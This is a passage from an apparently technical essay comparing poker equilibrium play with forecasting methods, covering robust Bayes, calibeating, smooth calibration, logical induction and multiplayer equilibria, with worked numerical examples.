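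This reply doesn't work for robust Bayes, because somebody has to supply the set of possible distributions. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the reasoner believes that the first has probability 1/2 and forecasts (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This guarantees an average loss of 1.5 bits if the belief is right, but the average loss is 2 bits if the first outcome never happens.

Poker programs that solve an abstraction of the game have a similar problem, but researchers can detect it by computing best responses under the real rules. A reasoner whose set of distributions is wrong can't run the same check, because it has no complete description of reality.

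### Opponents who want to win

Poker players have a reason to look for each other's weaknesses, whereas the weather has none. Grünwald and Dawid explicitly assume that Nature's behavior does not depend on what the decision maker does, so preparing for the worst distribution in the set can seem paranoid.

None of the guarantees depends on a motive, though. An equilibrium strategy is equally safe whether an opponent plays the most damaging reply out of malice or by accident. Defensive forecasts stay accurate by their own tests whether an enemy chooses the outcomes or a coin flip determines them.

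Motive affects how much a guarantee is worth. Opponents who want to win tend to move towards the worst case because they search for weaknesses, remember what worked and copy each other, as Go players did with the ring attack on KataGo. High exploitability is therefore a warning of future losses as well as an upper limit on them. A process that doesn't react to the forecaster has no such tendency, and its worst case may never occur. This is a serious objection to robust Bayes, which plans only for the worst case.

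Defensive forecasting and logical induction separate the bettor from the source of outcomes, so this objection has less force against them. The bettor wants money, but nobody has to place the bets. If a trader could profit, the prices have missed a pattern, and that mistake may cause the reasoner trouble elsewhere. Someone who is 90% sure that a fair coin will land heads will overpay for anything that depends on heads, even if the seller has never thought about the coin. A flaw in a poker strategy, by contrast, loses money only when an opponent's play happens to take advantage of it.

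### Bets that depend on the facts

An equilibrium poker strategy follows from the rules alone, so it is the same against everyone. Any beliefs about the opponent that would justify it can be completely wrong. In Kuhn poker, when the second player holds Q and faces a bet, calling and folding are equally good if the chance that the bettor holds J is 1/4. Suppose the bettor bets every K and never bluffs, but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. That chance is then zero, but an equilibrium second player still calls one time in three.

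This mistaken belief doesn't lower the second player's average result below the game value. A player holding a jack loses one ante on average against equilibrium play whether they bet or check, so the overall result stays at 1/18 of an ante per hand when the opponent refuses to bluff.

Suppose the second player also offers to trade tickets that pay a dollar if the bettor holds J, at the matching price of 25 cents. Anyone who has noticed that the bettor never bluffs can sell the second player a ticket after every bet and keep the 25 cents. The same probability is harmless as the basis of a poker strategy because mixing makes the second player's average result independent of how often the bettor bluffs. It is exploitable as a price because the ticket's value depends on how often the bettor bluffs.

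Bets on facts thus push prices towards the facts, though perhaps not very far. No part of equilibrium play does this. Chen and colleagues point out that a randomized method can achieve calibration without any knowledge of how the data arise, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, which is the sum of two scores that are both better when lower. The calibration score measures how far forecasts are from the frequencies that follow them, and the refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among occasions with the same forecast.

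Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another says 70% on odd days and 60% on even days. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error in the probability of rain, divided into these two parts.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% on odd days, 60% on even days | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |

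The second forecaster sorts the days perfectly but attaches the wrong numbers. Calibeating, a word that Foster and Hart coined, keeps the sorting and corrects the numbers. When the second forecaster says 70%, the calibeater announces how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast, which is 100%. When the second forecaster says 60%, the calibeater announces 0%. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), the new forecasts beat the old ones by at least the old ones' calibration score, apart from small error terms. In the example, this reduces the total error to almost nothing.

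Chen and colleagues show that any no-regret learner can be used for calibeating. They run a separate copy of the learner for each forecast the original forecaster uses, so one copy handles every day with a 70% forecast and another handles every day with a 60% forecast. Counterfactual regret minimization has a similar structure, with a separate regret matcher at each information set. The forecasting version is simpler because today's forecast doesn't affect which questions come up tomorrow, so the copies' regrets add up. Conversely, Chen and colleagues prove that any limit on how quickly regret can shrink also applies to calibeating. They also equate a forecaster's calibration error with a form of swap regret, the amount lost by not replacing each forecast with the best substitute in hindsight.

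The calibeater still needs a source that sorts the days, since a constant 50% forecast gives it no way to tell them apart. Settled bets can bring prices closer to the truth only if some trader, test or other forecaster detects the relevant pattern. A good record also doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue. Perdomo and Recht give the example of predicting a basketball player's next free throw from the past success rate. The arithmetic works for any sequence of shots, but no theorem about the algorithm supports the separate assumption that the next shot will resemble the earlier ones.

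### What safety costs

Equilibrium play gives up the extra money that weak opponents would lose to a best response, and trying to win it creates risk.

A reasoner who sets prices has no comparable profit to give up, because it aims only to avoid losing to the bettors. But overly cautious forecasts can be uninformative, as a constant forecast of 50% is.

In poker, safety and profit conflict because moving towards a best response to one opponent creates an opening for another. Moving a price closer to an event's true probability creates no such opening, since it reduces the most that any bettor can expect to make per share. Calibeating shows that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing the information in the original forecasts. Doing so adds a total error that grows like the number of distinct forecasts times the logarithm of the number of rounds. With eleven forecasts (0%, 10% and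 so on up to 100%) and 10,000 rounds, the total is about 100, or 0.01 per round, up to a constant factor. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues give a single method that calibeats at this rate and is itself calibrated.

So a forecaster who gets regular feedback gives up little for safety in the long run. Someone who must make a robust Bayesian forecast from a few known facts can't avoid the loss so easily. If the true distribution is (1/2, 1/2, 0), the forecast (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) loses half a bit more than necessary, and in betting terms that is worse than missing a profit. Grünwald and Dawid mention Kelly gambling, in which a bettor reinvests to maximize long-run growth, as a problem where logarithmic loss is clearly appropriate. If tickets that pay $1 were priced at the forecast probabilities, a bettor who knew the truth could put half their money on the first outcome at 50 cents a ticket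 and half on the second at 25 cents. Their money would stay the same if the first outcome happened and double if the second did, so on average it would double every two rounds.

In poker, an opponent who knows everything about an equilibrium strategy still can't push its average result below the game value. A forecaster chooses the robust forecast in a similar way, by minimizing the worst-case loss, but the forecast is still exploitable because someone who knows more about the world can keep taking money from anyone who bets on it.

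### Public prices and secret actions

A penalty kicker can announce the probabilities of shooting right, middle and left, but must keep the direction of each kick secret. A forecaster announces a price before anyone bets, which may seem as reckless as announcing the direction of a kick.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, examine what happens when forecasts leak. Suppose someone who controls the rain sees each forecast first and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains only on the even days, so it rains half the time, and every forecast is close to 50%.

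Under strict calibration this record is terrible, because it never rained after a forecast of 50.01% and always rained after 49.99%. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts, and by that standard the record is nearly perfect. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can achieve smooth calibration even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The method needs data from only a fixed number of recent rounds.

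The comparison with poker works better if a price corresponds to the kicker's probabilities instead of a particular kick. Both can be public, and both can take any value between 0 and 1. A kicker who plans to kick right with probability 5/12 still has to choose one side, so he must choose at random and keep the choice secret. A forecaster can announce 41.7% without making a random choice. But if the forecaster has to pass the strict test, randomization and secrecy are necessary, as in poker.

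Logical induction relies on continuity in the same way, since its traders see the current prices before they trade.

In some environments, unlike in poker, payoffs depend on the probabilities with which an agent chooses its options. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent chooses the first of two options with probability $p$. The first option pays $1/4 + p/2$, and the second pays $p/4$ more. Regret here is how much more the agent would have earned on average by taking the better-paying option, with both payoffs held fixed.

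| Probability of choosing the first option | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimizes regret always chooses the second option and gets the lowest possible reward. Philosophers disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, and some would defend the second option because it pays more than the first for any given $p$. Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rationality shouldn't require an agent to minimize its reward or to randomize. In poker, the payoffs depend on the cards and the actions actually taken, so low regret doesn't conflict with high winnings in this way.

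### More than two players

Equilibrium play in poker loses its guarantee when there are three or more players, because one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent at the program's expense. Belief has a stronger guarantee in this respect, because it still holds when a reasoner trades with many bettors. If two efficient traders cooperate, their combined trades are those of another efficient trader, which the logical induction criterion already covers. Defensive forecasting likewise needs only the sum of all the stakes.

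The difficulty returns when several reasoners use their beliefs to play a game with each other. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* shows that logical inductors of similar strength, playing the same game repeatedly, approach correlated equilibria. It also sketches, without proof, how they could fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If one inductor starts by going straight on even days and the other on odd days, each learns to swerve on the other's days. The pattern can then sustain itself, because an inductor that goes straight on the other's day crashes.

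The result requires that no player treats its own move as evidence about the others' moves. Suppose a logical inductor plays matching pennies against an opponent powerful enough to simulate its decisions. The inductor gets the largest reward if the coins differ, a small reward if both show heads, and nothing if both show tails. Apart from rare random experiments, the opponent always matches, so the inductor learns to show heads nearly every time. This is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. An equilibrium player would randomize and keep the draw secret, so the opponent couldn't predict it with any amount of computing power.

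If every player chooses actions using forecasts that are smoothly calibrated in Foster and Hart's sense, play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period, with any number of players. Ordinary calibrated learning brings only the long-run average of play close to a correlated equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium result depends on finding fixed points. If outcomes are a continuous function of the forecast, a smoothly calibrated method must nearly always make forecasts close to the outcomes they produce. Foster and Hart connect this with the complexity class PPAD, which also contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, so their method must in general be more complex than those for ordinary calibration.
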